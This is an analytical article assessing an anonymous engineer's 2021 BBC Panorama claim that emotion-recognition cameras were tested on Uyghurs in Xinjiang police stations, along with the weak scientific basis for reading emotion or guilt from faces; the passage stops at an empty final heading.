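# BBC Panorama's 2021 report of emotion-recognition trials on Uyghurs in Xinjiang police stations

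## What the engineer told Panorama

In May 2021 an anonymous software engineer told *Panorama*, the BBC's current affairs programme, that he had installed cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. He said the Chinese government had tested them on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who live in the region. The cameras' software purported to read emotions from a person's face, and he compared it to a lie detector. BBC One broadcast his claim on 26 May in the film "Are You Scared Yet, Human?"

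The film, *Are You Scared Yet, Human?*, dealt with artificial intelligence in general. The BBC's listing covers topics from Amazon's Alexa and cancer care to autonomous weapons and the AI race between China and the United States, with one sentence on the Chinese police. Church Times' *TV review* (2021) discusses data harvesting, Chinese street cameras and weapons but does not mention the engineer. TV Tonight's *Four Corners* (2021), a notice for the Australian rebroadcast that August, does not mention him either. Several news outlets, however, reported his claim on the day of the broadcast, and they printed most of what he is known to have said.

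### Xinjiang before the broadcast

Uyghurs speak a Turkic language and are predominantly Sunni Muslims. At the 1953 census, they made up over 75 per cent of Xinjiang's population. They now make up about 45 per cent of its 25.85 million people, according to a 2022 assessment by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The share of Han Chinese, the country's majority, rose from 7 per cent to about 42 per cent, largely through migration that government policy encouraged.

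Beijing presents its policy in the region as counter-terrorism. The State Council Information Office's white paper *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019) says there were thousands of attacks between 1990 and the end of 2016 and lists many of them. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, far outside Xinjiang. That May, attackers drove two vehicles into a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, and set off a bomb, killing 39. The government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign the same month.

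Critics object to how far the campaign reached. OHCHR found that official lists of signs of extremism included big beards, suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco, and refusing to watch television. It also examined a leaked list, which it judged highly likely to be authentic, of 311 people from one district whom the authorities had sent to what they call Vocational Education and Training Centres. The listed reasons included having too many children, wearing a veil and having applied for a passport.

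OHCHR concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place in these centres at least from 2017 to 2019, but it could not confirm a total. Researchers it cited estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of adults from the minority groups were in some form of detention in the counties and townships they studied. Ordinary prison sentences also grew longer. In 2017, 87 per cent of sentences in Xinjiang were for five years or more, up from about 11 per cent before. China's government says that the centres have closed, and it told OHCHR that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies", as WorldECR (2022) reported. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), still described a decade of repression that amounts to crimes against humanity.

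Surveillance accompanied detention. Drawing on leaked police documents and outside research, OHCHR described a system of iris scans, facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints, and a police data platform that flags people for follow-up. The authorities also built "convenience police stations", small surveillance hubs placed several hundred yards apart at intersections and at the entrances to parks, banks and shopping malls, according to the magazine Noema. Darren Byler of the University of Colorado, quoted in *China is reportedly testing AI emotion detection software on Uyghurs* (Martin, 2021), said that Uyghurs routinely had to give DNA samples to local officials and that most had to install a government phone app that collected their contacts and text messages. Police in Xinjiang were thus already sorting people by indicators, often before anyone had committed an offence, and the system the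 engineer described would have added another indicator.

### Reading a face and recognising one

Facial recognition identifies a person, or confirms an identity, by comparing a face with stored images. Emotion recognition may start from the same picture, but it is meant to infer what the person feels, intends or is hiding. Such systems can also use gaze, voice, gesture, heart rate, face temperature and skin conductivity, and some aim to detect deception or trustworthiness, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). An officer can check a facial recognition match against an identity card, but there is no similar record for checking an emotion, and scientists disagree about whether faces reliably reveal emotions.

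Much of the coverage confused emotion recognition with facial recognition. The Daily Beast's *China Subjected Uighurs to Cruel Tests of Facial Recognition Systems* names the wrong technology in its headline, since the trials were of emotion recognition. *China tests AI ‘emotion-detection’ software on Uighur Muslims* (Muzaffar, 2021), the most detailed of the news stories, ended with a patent that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed in July 2018 for a product that could identify people by ethnicity. The patent is relevant to how Chinese firms have treated Uyghurs, but it is not evidence that anyone built a camera to read their emotions.

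Emotion recognition was already a business in China when the programme aired. ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement*, a report on the Chinese market and its implications for human rights, had come out in January 2021. According to an endnote in *Suspect AI* (2020), which cites a 2019 press report, emotion recognition was apparently in place in Xinjiang and with public security bureaus (local police authorities) elsewhere in China.

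### What he said, what he showed, what he kept back

The engineer said he had installed the systems in police stations in Xinjiang. "We placed the emotion detection camera 3m from the subject," he told the programme, as quoted by Muzaffar. The software analysed very small changes in facial expression and skin pores, then drew a pie chart in which a red segment represented a negative or anxious state of mind. He also compared Uyghurs to laboratory rats, saying that the government ran a range of experiments on them.

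The engineer said the software was for "pre-judgement without any credible evidence", according to The New Arab's *Chinese authorities testing 'emotion-recognition' technology on Muslim Uighurs* (2021). The phrase reads more like his own verdict on the software than like language from a manufacturer's specification. ActuIA, a French AI news site, paraphrased it as judging Uyghurs automatically, but "automatically" goes further than the phrase he used.

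The news stories differ slightly on the restraint chairs, which lock a person's wrists and ankles in metal. In Muzaffar's account, the engineer describes police practice, saying that police in Xinjiang use the chairs. The New Arab and The Daily Beast both report that the test subjects were in the chairs while the software analysed their faces. The second version is more serious, since a person locked into a chair has every reason to look anxious. Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, saw the engineer's material and made much the same objection.

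The chairs are well documented. Over two-thirds of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed said police had held them in stations before transferring them to a centre, and they described being beaten at the stations while strapped into a "tiger chair". China has defended the chairs before the UN Committee against Torture as a way to stop suspects from escaping, hurting themselves or attacking staff. OHCHR's account of the interviews does not mention a camera that reads emotions.

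The engineer also showed *Panorama* photographs of five Uyghurs on whom, he claimed, the government had tested the system. A photograph cannot show that software scored a person's emotions, so viewers have to take the engineer's word for that.

The engineer may have shown the BBC more than photographs. ActuIA reported that he gave the BBC evidence of how the developers trained the system to detect slight changes of expression, whereas in Muzaffar's story he only spoke about the training. Martin mentioned a "real-life example" of the pie charts, in which most people came out overwhelmingly red. Real output from a working system would be much stronger evidence than a photograph of someone who had supposedly sat in front of it. But it is unclear from the press reports whether the charts came from a police station, a demonstration or a sales document.

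The engineer withheld his name and his company's name because he feared for his safety. The missing company name is the bigger obstacle to checking his account, because a researcher could have used it to look for a contract with a public security bureau, a product brochure or a patent that matched his description. The Chinese embassy in London responded with a general statement about the rights of ethnic groups, which did not help to verify his account.

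### From the camera to the police officer

For a system like this to help police make decisions, a camera has to record the face, software has to measure it, a model has to convert the measurements into an emotion label, and an officer has to draw a conclusion from that label. The engineer described some of these steps more fully than others.

The engineer said the camera stood three metres away, so the system did not use sensors attached to the body, as a polygraph does. The press reports don't give the camera's resolution, the lighting or the length of a session. A skin pore is a fraction of a millimetre across, and an ordinary wide-angle security camera would not resolve one from three metres. If he meant the phrase about skin pores literally, the equipment must have been better than that.

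Software that measures expressions typically finds the face in each video frame, marks points such as the brows and the corners of the mouth, and tracks how they move. The engineer's phrase "minute changes in facial expressions" roughly matches this. His mention of "skin pores" is harder to explain. The developers may have wanted to detect sweat, or he may have been loosely describing fine skin texture.

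To infer an emotion from these measurements, developers usually train a model on many faces that people have labelled as anxious, calm, angry and so on. The model learns which measurements tend to go with which label, so its output depends on whose faces were used and who labelled them. The reports do not name a model or describe any training data, so readers cannot tell whether the faces included any Uyghurs or anyone under police interrogation.

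Even the pie chart is ambiguous. If 60 per cent of the circle is red, the software may have labelled the person anxious in 60 per cent of the video frames. It may instead have given a 60 per cent probability to "anxious" for the session as a whole, which would reflect the model's confidence, not how long or how strongly the person felt anything. An officer looking at the chart could not tell which it was unless somebody had explained it.

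The account is thinnest on how police used the results. A red segment does not establish guilt, so someone has to decide how much red is too much and whether it leads to a longer interrogation, an entry in a file, a transfer to a centre or nothing. The term "pre-judgement" suggests the chart's intended use, but the press reports contain no threshold, no instruction to officers and no case in which a chart changed what happened to a detainee. They also give no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the system flagged people wrongly. They give no dates, no count of police stations and no number of test subjects beyond the five in the photographs.

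Most of the detail is about the room, the distance and the screen, which a man who installed the equipment could have seen himself. The developers or the police would have known most of the missing facts.

### Tested, used or trained

The BBC and the news outlets differed on how the software was used. In its listing, the BBC wrote that AI was "being used by police in China" to read detainees' emotions and help decide whether they were guilty. It did not mention a trial or Uyghurs. Muzaffar and The New Arab described testing, and The Daily Beast described tests "to develop" the software. National Technology News wrote "tested" in its headline, *AI emotion-sensors ‘tested on Uyghurs in Xinjiang’*, but "used" in the first line. *Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021), an essay on surveillance in Xinjiang, opens with a very similar scene in which a man strapped into a tiger chair is used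 to "train" the software.

The accusation against the authorities depends on whether the software was used, tested or trained on detainees. If police used it, its charts fed into decisions about real suspects, and a wrong reading could have led to someone losing their freedom. If they only tested it, the charts might have been discarded, but it was still an experiment on people who were in no position to refuse. If the software was trained on the detainees, their faces became part of the data the model learned from, and so part of any product the company went on to sell. The engineer described software trained to detect small changes in expression, but that does not establish that its makers trained it on the detainees.

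The engineer spoke of "test subjects" and "experiments", which fits testing best. "Pre-judgement" concerns what the software was for. Both could be true, since a company could run a trial on real detainees in a working police station while officers watched the screen and drew their own conclusions. The BBC may also have had material for the stronger wording in its listing that the newspapers did not repeat. But based on the press reports, "tested" is the safer verb, because nothing in them shows a chart helping to settle anyone's guilt or innocence.

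## Whether the account can be believed

None of the outlets that repeated the engineer's claim in May 2021 reported checking it themselves, so readers depend on how well the BBC knew its source. The press reports don't make clear whether the BBC's journalists knew which company he worked for and agreed not to name it, or whether he never told them. If they knew, they could have looked into the company before putting him on air. Otherwise, they had little beyond the man himself and the material he brought.

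Panorama's source may have been telling the truth, or he may have invented or twisted the story, as Chinese officials say of Xinjiang witnesses in general. The cautious view is that his account is plausible but unproven.

### The case for believing him

The engineer's account is more believable because he mostly kept to what an installer would have seen. Someone who made up a story to damage the Chinese government could easily have added a detainee who was imprisoned because of the software. He went further once, when he said the government used Uyghurs for "various experiments", which a man who fitted cameras was not well placed to know.

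His oddest detail, the skin pores, makes more sense given what Chinese companies were selling. ARTICLE 19 lists ten companies that supplied emotion recognition for public security, and several claimed to read the skin as well as, or instead of, the facial muscles. Miaodong, a start-up in Guizhou province, looked for blood flow in the face, and so did NuraLogix, a Canadian firm working with the Chinese camera maker Joyware. An installer who half understood such a product might well have talked about pores. That is a guess, but a technician is more likely than someone inventing a story to make this kind of mistake.

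A trial in a police station also fits how these companies do business. In late 2019 the chief executive of EmoKit, another of the ten, described a pilot in which police in Qujing, in south-western China, would test its interrogation technology. EmoKit planned to use the results when it applied to supply the Ministry of Public Security. According to one source that ARTICLE 19 cites, the company had also obtained 20 terabytes of interrogation video from a police department in southern China. The engineer described much the same arrangement in Xinjiang, where suspects were even less able to object.

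The engineer's anonymity is easier to excuse than it would be in most countries. In early June 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, heard witnesses describe torture and sexual assault in Xinjiang. Two days after the hearings ended, Xinjiang officials presented relatives of Uyghurs at a news conference to speak against those witnesses, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur Relatives Deployed by China to Counter Abuse Testimony Rejected as ‘Forced’*. An engineer with family in China could have expected officials to use his relatives in a similar way if he had given his name.

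### What Chinese officials said

The Chinese embassy in London said that "political and social rights of all ethnic groups are guaranteed". It added that people of every background get along and lead stable, peaceful lives, "with no restriction to personal freedom". Muzaffar printed the statement, and ActuIA reported that the embassy would not give further information.

The embassy's quoted statement does not mention cameras, emotion recognition or police stations. Taken literally, "no restriction to personal freedom" would rule out a man locked into a chair, but it would also rule out every other arrest in the region. The statement is too sweeping to count as a denial of the engineer's claim, and it isn't an admission either. The embassy had no company, police station or date to ask Beijing about, and it could have issued the same text whether or not the trials took place.

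The embassy was more direct later that year, when the BBC interviewed a man who said he had done forced labour in Xinjiang. It called his allegation a downright lie, according to Xinhua's *Embassy refutes groundless BBC report on Xinjiang* (2021). The contrast is only weak evidence, because the embassy maintained that Xinjiang had no forced labour at all, and its spokesperson could therefore reject the man's story without looking into it.

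The foreign ministry in Beijing did not address the claim at its briefings on 26 and 28 May, and its transcripts show no questions about the film on either day. Its silence on 26 May means little, because the ministry posted that day's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2021*, six minutes before The Independent published Muzaffar's story. On 28 May, when asked about a statement by Japan and the European Union, Zhao said of Hong Kong and Xinjiang, "There are no human rights issues whatsoever."

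The Xinjiang government is not known to have specifically denied the account, although its spokesmen had plenty of opportunities at press conferences. *The 55th Press Conference of Xinjiang Uygur Autonomous Region on Xinjiang-related Issues* (Chinese Consulate General in Toronto, 2021) covers one held four months after the broadcast. There were so many that a spokesman may have mentioned the engineer in passing without anyone connecting the remark with the programme.

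Chinese officials disputed the BBC's Xinjiang reporting in general. In February 2021 Xu Guixiang, a senior Xinjiang official, accused the BBC of slander and said its reporters had filmed people in Aksu prefecture without their consent (Mo, 2021, *Xinjiang accuses BBC of lying, spreading rumors*). In March the embassy's chargé d'affaires said the BBC's Xinjiang reports were "packed with lies". The BBC rejected this and stood by its journalism, according to the International Federation of Journalists.

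Officials also attacked the evidence and the witnesses. In a statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020), an official complained that a BBC report on detention in Xinjiang relied on a drug dealer's video and several text messages. At the 26 May briefing, Zhao said the Uyghur Tribunal "falsifies evidence and recruits actors". He pointed out that the tribunal had tried to raise £50,000 and received only about £7,000, but the shortfall has no bearing on whether its witnesses lied. The complaint about thin evidence is more serious and applies to *Panorama* too. The programme had one anonymous source, and the exhibits he is known to have shown could not prove that software had scored anyone.

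A sceptic can make a stronger case than the officials did. Nearly every detail of the engineer's story was public before May 2021, including the restraint chairs, the dense network of police stations and the companies selling emotion recognition to police. Anyone who had read the reporting could have put the account together, so its fit with known facts is weaker evidence than it seems. The story could also be misleading without being a lie. The engineer might have installed cameras with an emotion feature that the police never used, or watched a single sales demonstration and mistaken it for a programme of experiments. The press reports do not rule out either possibility.

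The officials' record gives little reason to rely on their general denials. In April 2021 Xu said that 343 of the 380 buildings an Australian research institute had identified as detention facilities were places such as schools, hospitals, homes and shops, Jun Mai reported in the South China Morning Post. Even by Xu's count, that left 37 buildings. Voice of America, which the US government funds, rated his statement false. But a false statement about detention buildings does not show that the engineer's story about cameras is true.

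### What Human Rights Watch's reaction adds

Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch saw the engineer's evidence and called it "shocking material". Her reaction does not show that the material was genuine, because a good forgery would have shocked her just as much. To authenticate it, she would have had to find out where and when the photographs were taken, who the five people were, and whether the pie charts came from software running in a police station. The press reports do not say that she did any of this, or that the BBC told her who the engineer was.

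The rest of her comment, that the software treated understandable nerves as a sign of guilt, assumes the trials took place. It is a good argument against using such a system, but it would hold even if the trials had never happened. Her reaction is some evidence for the account, since a specialist on China would probably have noticed a crude fake, though a careful one would be harder to spot.

In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police in Xinjiang used with their data platform. From this and other research, it described how the platform and some checkpoints work together to restrict people's movements according to the threat the authorities think they pose. Another researcher could examine the same app and dispute these findings, but nobody can test Richardson's opinion this way because it concerns material that the public has not seen in full.

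### Evidence that does not come from the engineer

No published record from anyone other than the engineer corroborates the claim that emotion-reading cameras were tested on Uyghurs in Xinjiang police stations. Some separate evidence suggests that police in Xinjiang used similar technology, while the rest shows only that companies were selling it in China.

The best evidence of similar use is in ARTICLE 19's survey of 27 companies, ten of them in public security. Its researchers searched two Chinese academic databases and a company directory that listed 19 firms under an emotion recognition tag. They kept eight of those firms and added 19 others mentioned in articles about the eight. They relied mainly on company websites, marketing material and news coverage. Their stated method did not include visiting police stations or examining equipment, and they warned that some of the companies might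 no longer exist.

One of the ten, Xinktech, makes an interrogation system called Lingshi, which tracks 68 points on the face and claims to detect eight emotions. At a conference, its chief executive, Ling Zhihui, discussed the results of the company's products in Wuxi, Wuhan and Xinjiang. Xinktech also reportedly sells Lingshi to police and prosecutors in seven parts of China, including Xinjiang. These details are close to what the engineer described, and ARTICLE 19 published them four months before he appeared on television. But a company has a reason to exaggerate its customer list, and the survey does not identify the people Xinktech's customers in Xinjiang used the system on. Nothing connects the engineer to Xinktech, and his description would also fit several of its competitors.

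Pilots by Alpha Hawkeye, which sells systems that are supposed to pick out dangerous people in crowds, are weaker support. The company ran them with local authorities at rail or subway stations in several cities, including Urumqi. ARTICLE 19 found the company's description ambiguous about whether the pilots included emotion recognition or only face recognition. If they only matched faces, they are not even evidence of similar use. ZNV Liwei reportedly supplied police in Xinjiang with "smart public security products", but its website also does not make clear whether these could read emotions.

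Press reports from China's 2019 Public Security Expo, the country's largest surveillance fair, also suggest similar use. TechNode (2019) quoted Li Xiaoyu, a policing expert and Communist Party official from Xinjiang, as saying that emotion recognition can "rapidly identify criminal suspects by analyzing their mental state". HackerNoon, which places Li at the police bureau in the city of Altay, also quotes Li as saying, "We have already started using it." Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech* (2019) reported that China said it was rolling the technology out in Xinjiang.

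All three sites credit the Financial Times, so they count as one source. The most important part, the sentence about having started, comes from the least reliable of the three and does not appear in TechNode's version. Still, Li, a Xinjiang official, was promoting the technology to a foreign newspaper a year and a half before the engineer spoke. But Li was talking about catching terrorists and smugglers, and did not mention testing anything on detainees.

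*The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*, an article by Darren Byler for the Newlines Institute, cites documents from a company called Lonbon, according to which companies had installed face recognition and "emotion or affect recognition" throughout the region's prison system. The evidence in the endnote falls well short of that claim. It consists of an announcement that Lonbon had won a bid to supply video intercoms to seven Xinjiang prisons, and two general items on "smart prisons". Byler also warns there that he is only documenting how employees of such companies describe their products.

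Other evidence concerns only the Chinese market for the technology. Inverse, citing an interview in the Guardian, reported that the company Taigusys had contracts with more than 300 Chinese prisons and detention centres, but it did not say that any were in Xinjiang. Global Times' *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021), an article in a state newspaper, describes officers at a highway checkpoint who stop a car because an AI system flags its passengers as strangely nervous, and then find drugs. The article counts against the possible defence that Chinese police would have no interest in such technology, but it does not place the technology in Xinjiang.

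Procurement records could help test the engineer's account because they show what the police bought. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records to map surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi found that public security bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-based biometric technology. This supports the engineer's account of who the customers were. The study's summary does not mention emotion recognition, so it does not establish whether the bureaus bought anything like the system he described.

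*Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) describes a software kit from the website of Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment. The kit listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes it could detect in a face. This shows that a major supplier to Xinjiang was willing to build a tool that singled out Uyghurs, but it is not evidence that anyone tried to read their emotions. Healy works for IPVM, a research and news organisation that covers the surveillance industry. Healy wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, but Zhao's attack on the tribunal does not affect this finding, since the kit came from Dahua.

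Healy also reported that Tiandy, another Chinese surveillance company, sold police a "Smart Interrogation Table" that uses tiger chairs. Tiandy's office in Urumqi promoted an interrogation product that it said police and courts in Xinjiang were using. Healy does not say whether that product was the table or whether it could read emotions. But Tiandy sold restraint chairs and interrogation technology as a package, which makes it less strange that the engineer described the two together.

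### How later accounts dropped the engineer

Some writers reported the engineer's claim as fact, starting on the day of the broadcast. Muzaffar's headline reports China's testing of the software without mentioning a source. The story's first sentence says that a software engineer "has revealed" the tests, which implies they took place. Muzaffar uses "claimed" only later, about the photographs and the pie chart.

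Some later versions omit the engineer altogether. University of Notre Dame's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, a short entry on a technology ethics site, summarises the BBC's article as describing "how a Chinese software company tested their emotion recognition software on the Uyghurs". The entry does not mention that the information came from one anonymous engineer, and it attributes the tests to a company, whereas he accused the government. Clarke opens by describing the man in the tiger chair in the present tense, as fact. The word "allegedly" there applies to what the man's expression indicates, not to whether anyone strapped him in and filmed him.

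ActuIA kept the attribution and wrote that the engineer "claimed" to have installed the cameras. The attribution matters because anyone who looks the story up years later will find a newspaper, a university and a foreign policy essay that seem to agree, though all three may rely on the same interview.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be an output file from the software that gave a detainee's name or identity number, the police station, the date and the score. If relatives or leaked police lists could place that person in the station at the time, little doubt would remain. The original photograph files would be weaker evidence, even if their metadata showed when and where the pictures were taken. But they could seriously undermine the account if they turned out to come from another province or from a sales brochure.

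If the company's name became public, researchers could start with the database described in ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, which holds some 76,000 Chinese government notices about buying surveillance technology, dated from 2004 to May 2020. A notice in which a Xinjiang public security bureau asked for emotion recognition would be strong evidence of similar use, and a contract with the engineer's company would be stronger. Finding nothing would prove much less. EmoKit's pilot in Qujing was a step towards becoming a police supplier, and a company that lends its equipment for such a trial may never appear in a purchasing record. Online records can also be removed, as when Dahua deleted its software kit after the references to Uyghurs were discovered.

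A second witness might be easier to find than a document. One of the engineer's colleagues or a former police officer could confirm the installation. Interviewers who already ask former detainees about tiger chairs could also ask whether police ever sat them about three metres from a camera and questioned them while an officer watched a chart. The BBC could also privately show an independent examiner the engineer's full material and, if it knows them, his name and his employer's.

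## Whether a camera can detect emotion or guilt

Developers have become good at measuring how a face moves. It is much less certain that the movement reveals an emotion, and there is very little evidence that anyone can tell from a person's emotions whether they committed a crime.

Researchers usually describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides them into "action units" such as a raised inner brow. Wang (2026), in *欢迎试用 FacePhys Findings 科研平台*, announces a research device from a group at Tsinghua University that codes 52 such units and measures heart rate by camera to within two beats a minute. The announcement also lists emotion analysis as a function, but gives no margin of error for it. Anyone can check the heart rate against a sensor clipped to the same person's finger. Emotions have no such check, so researchers mostly compare faces with what people say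 they feel, or with what observers think they feel. For this reason Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, object to the word "accuracy" in this field and argue that the studies measure agreement between people.

### Why proponents expect it to work

Basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s, holds that people everywhere express a few emotions with the same facial movements. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In one study, Ekman had members of the Fore, a remote people in Papua New Guinea, listen to short stories and show how their faces would look if they were the person described. He showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words to label each expression.

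The students picked the intended emotion 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 per cent for sadness, 51 per cent for anger and 46 per cent for disgust. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time, so these results are impressive for two groups with so little in common. But the students were right only 27 per cent of the time for surprise and 18 per cent for fear, and Barrett and colleagues count neither as better than chance. The Fore were also posing, so the study shows how they thought a frightened face looks.

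The idea that matters most to police is Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen's argument that a person who hides an emotion still betrays it in micro-expressions, facial movements too brief to control. HTX (2024), a Singapore government agency, told a general audience that a determined liar can beat a polygraph, but that AI could soon help interrogators catch the fleeting signs that nobody can suppress.

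Chinese vendors make a similar pitch. At a police equipment fair in 2019, Taigusys told buyers that its interrogation tools made the polygraph unnecessary, according to ARTICLE 19. Police can also run the software on old recordings. Most of these companies combine facial expressions with signals such as heart rate, reasoning that a suspect who keeps a straight face probably can't also control their pulse.

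Some Chinese psychologists who support this research are more cautious than the vendors. In *隐藏情绪分析与识别方法*, a paper on detecting hidden emotions published less than a year before the *Panorama* broadcast, 王, 邹 and colleagues (2020) call micro-expressions an important channel and public security a typical use. They propose adding facial colour, gaze and contactless physiological measurements. But they also write that micro-expressions are hard to recognise, that little research exists on hidden emotions, and that the work is not yet in wide practical use.

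Combining signals helps when each one fails for a different reason. If bad lighting makes the camera misjudge a face, data from a microphone may correct the error. But an innocent person who is terrified has a tense face, a fast pulse and a strained voice all at once. These signals all point to fear, but they don't show whether the person is guilty. According to Barrett and colleagues, heart rate and similar measures don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another either, so a racing pulse could equally be a sign of anger.

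### How often the face matches the feeling

Barrett and four co-authors wrote the best-known critique of the theory. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019). They mainly assessed the reliability and specificity of facial expressions. Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and specificity is how far they make that face only when they feel that emotion. Police would need both, because even if most angry people scowl, a scowl doesn't show that someone is angry if people also scowl when they concentrate.

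On reliability, the review relied heavily on a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 47 earlier studies covering 3,599 people. On average, the expected face appeared in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.32. In an earlier, smaller version, the expected face appeared more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear. Specificity was harder to judge because most studies did not report how often the face appeared without the emotion, which is the figure that would matter to an innocent suspect.

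Whether someone shows the expected expression can also depend on who is watching. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. All eight in the first study smiled this way while interacting with someone.

In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), the same psychologists, Durán and Fernández-Dols, found that emotions and their predicted expressions had an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when only complete expressions were counted, and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

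Defenders of the theory accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, pointed out that the association was up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They are right that this is a respectable result for their field, and it counts against the idea that faces are meaningless. But a correlation of 0.30 means that one variable accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. That may be enough to support a theory about people in general, but it is far too weak to judge one person in a police station.

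Some newer studies found closer links between what people feel and what they show. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a 2024 study of competitive tennis matches, reported correlations within each player of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. These correlations are much stronger, but they concern how intensely a player felt and showed a positive or negative emotion when everyone already knew who had won the point. A police officer doesn't have that kind of knowledge about what caused a person's emotion.

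*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, is probably the best recent evidence for the defenders. The researchers recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos and could predict the average emotional experience of each video from the average expressions, with what they call remarkable accuracy. Facial movements also had largely the same meaning across cultures. But individuals varied a great deal, and an interrogator with only one face to go on can't average over many people, as a film studio can when it tests whether a scene frightens audiences.

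The training material is another weak point. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, complain that research has traditionally used posed faces, and they distinguish the face a person makes from what observers see in it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency, and fear was one of them. But laboratory studies could not find the expected face in people who were actually afraid, so a model trained on performances could learn to detect acted fear rather than real fear. However, laboratories are not allowed to frighten volunteers as badly as an arrest would, and real terror may be easier to see.

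Barrett and colleagues wrote that reading emotions from facial movements alone may entirely lack validity "no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms". But they object to reading faces without context, and recommend recording faces, voices, bodies and situations together. A current model could take in a whole interrogation, including the words. Vendors are moving in that direction. Zhang reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a 2026 exhibition in Beijing showed analysis enhanced by large language models, and cameras that they said could measure even a suspect's core motivation.

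Such a system might well guess emotions better than the software of 2021. But much of the improvement would come from information the officer in the room already has, namely that the person is under arrest and what the police have accused them of. To detect guilt, developers would still need many recorded interrogations in which someone had independently established whether the person was guilty.

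### What the vendors counted as correct

Interrogation software from Miaodong, a start-up in Guizhou, was reputedly right only 50 per cent of the time at first. According to ARTICLE 19, the company said that accuracy rose to 80 per cent after police in Liupanshui shared several archived interrogation videos. Neither figure comes with a description of the test.

"Correct" could mean that the software named the same emotion as a police officer who watched the video, or that it flagged people who later confessed or whom a court convicted. If officers supplied the answers, the software was trained to reproduce their judgments. Confessions are no better as a standard where police use force to get them. The results could also be misleading if Miaodong tested the software on the videos used to train it, because a model can memorise its examples. Even the mix of cases could explain the improvement.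 If 80 per cent of the people in the test videos were guilty, a program that labelled everyone guilty would be correct 80 per cent of the time.

Xinktech, which reportedly sells its interrogation system in Xinjiang, disclosed that it worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video containing four million samples of emotion data. A model trained on these labels can only learn what police officers see in suspects' faces.

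The other well-known success story comes from the railway station at Yiwu, in eastern China. According to a local news report, the authorities there caught 153 "criminals" between October 2014 and October 2015, about three a week, with the help of Alpha Hawkeye's system. The headline was about a two-day trial that found five people carrying two state identity cards, which, unlike an emotion, can be verified objectively. But the report, as ARTICLE 19 describes it, does not give the number of innocent passengers the system flagged, so readers cannot tell whether it beat random checks. Officers who stop enough travellers at a busy station will find some offenders however they choose whom to stop.

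Global Times reported that Alpha Hawkeye, also known as Alpha Eye, picked out the one real sniper among eight soldiers on a state broadcaster's programme in 2018, faster than a well-known psychologist. A random guess would have been right one time in eight, and it is not obvious which emotion would distinguish a sniper from other soldiers.

### How the American and European programmes fared

Chinese police researchers and vendors often cite foreign programmes as proof that the idea works. The main one is SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), which the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched in 2007. Trained officers, not emotion-reading cameras, watched airport passengers for behaviour and facial expressions that supposedly indicated stress, fear or deception.

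The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes. Its report *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (2013) quotes the accuracy rate as 54 per cent. The Department of Homeland Security had published its own validation study in 2011, but GAO found that flaws in the study's method limited its usefulness.

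These studies tested human observers, and software may notice signs that people miss. But part of the problem was the list of signs, and detecting an invalid sign more precisely does not help. A follow-up, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), found that the TSA lacked valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators on its revised list. A decade after the launch, the agency also had no data on whether its behaviour detection worked.

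Europe's iBorderCtrl did use cameras, scanning travellers' faces for signs of deception while they answered questions. The project ran trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Reporters from The Intercept, an American news site, tried the system in 2019 and said it immediately produced a false positive, meaning it flagged someone wrongly, though one failure does not establish an error rate. Critics also objected to the false positives in the project's own data, and ARTICLE 19 says the system's potential for discrimination led to its withdrawal. Chinese marketing material tends to leave out how both programmes ended.

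### What 80 per cent accuracy would mean

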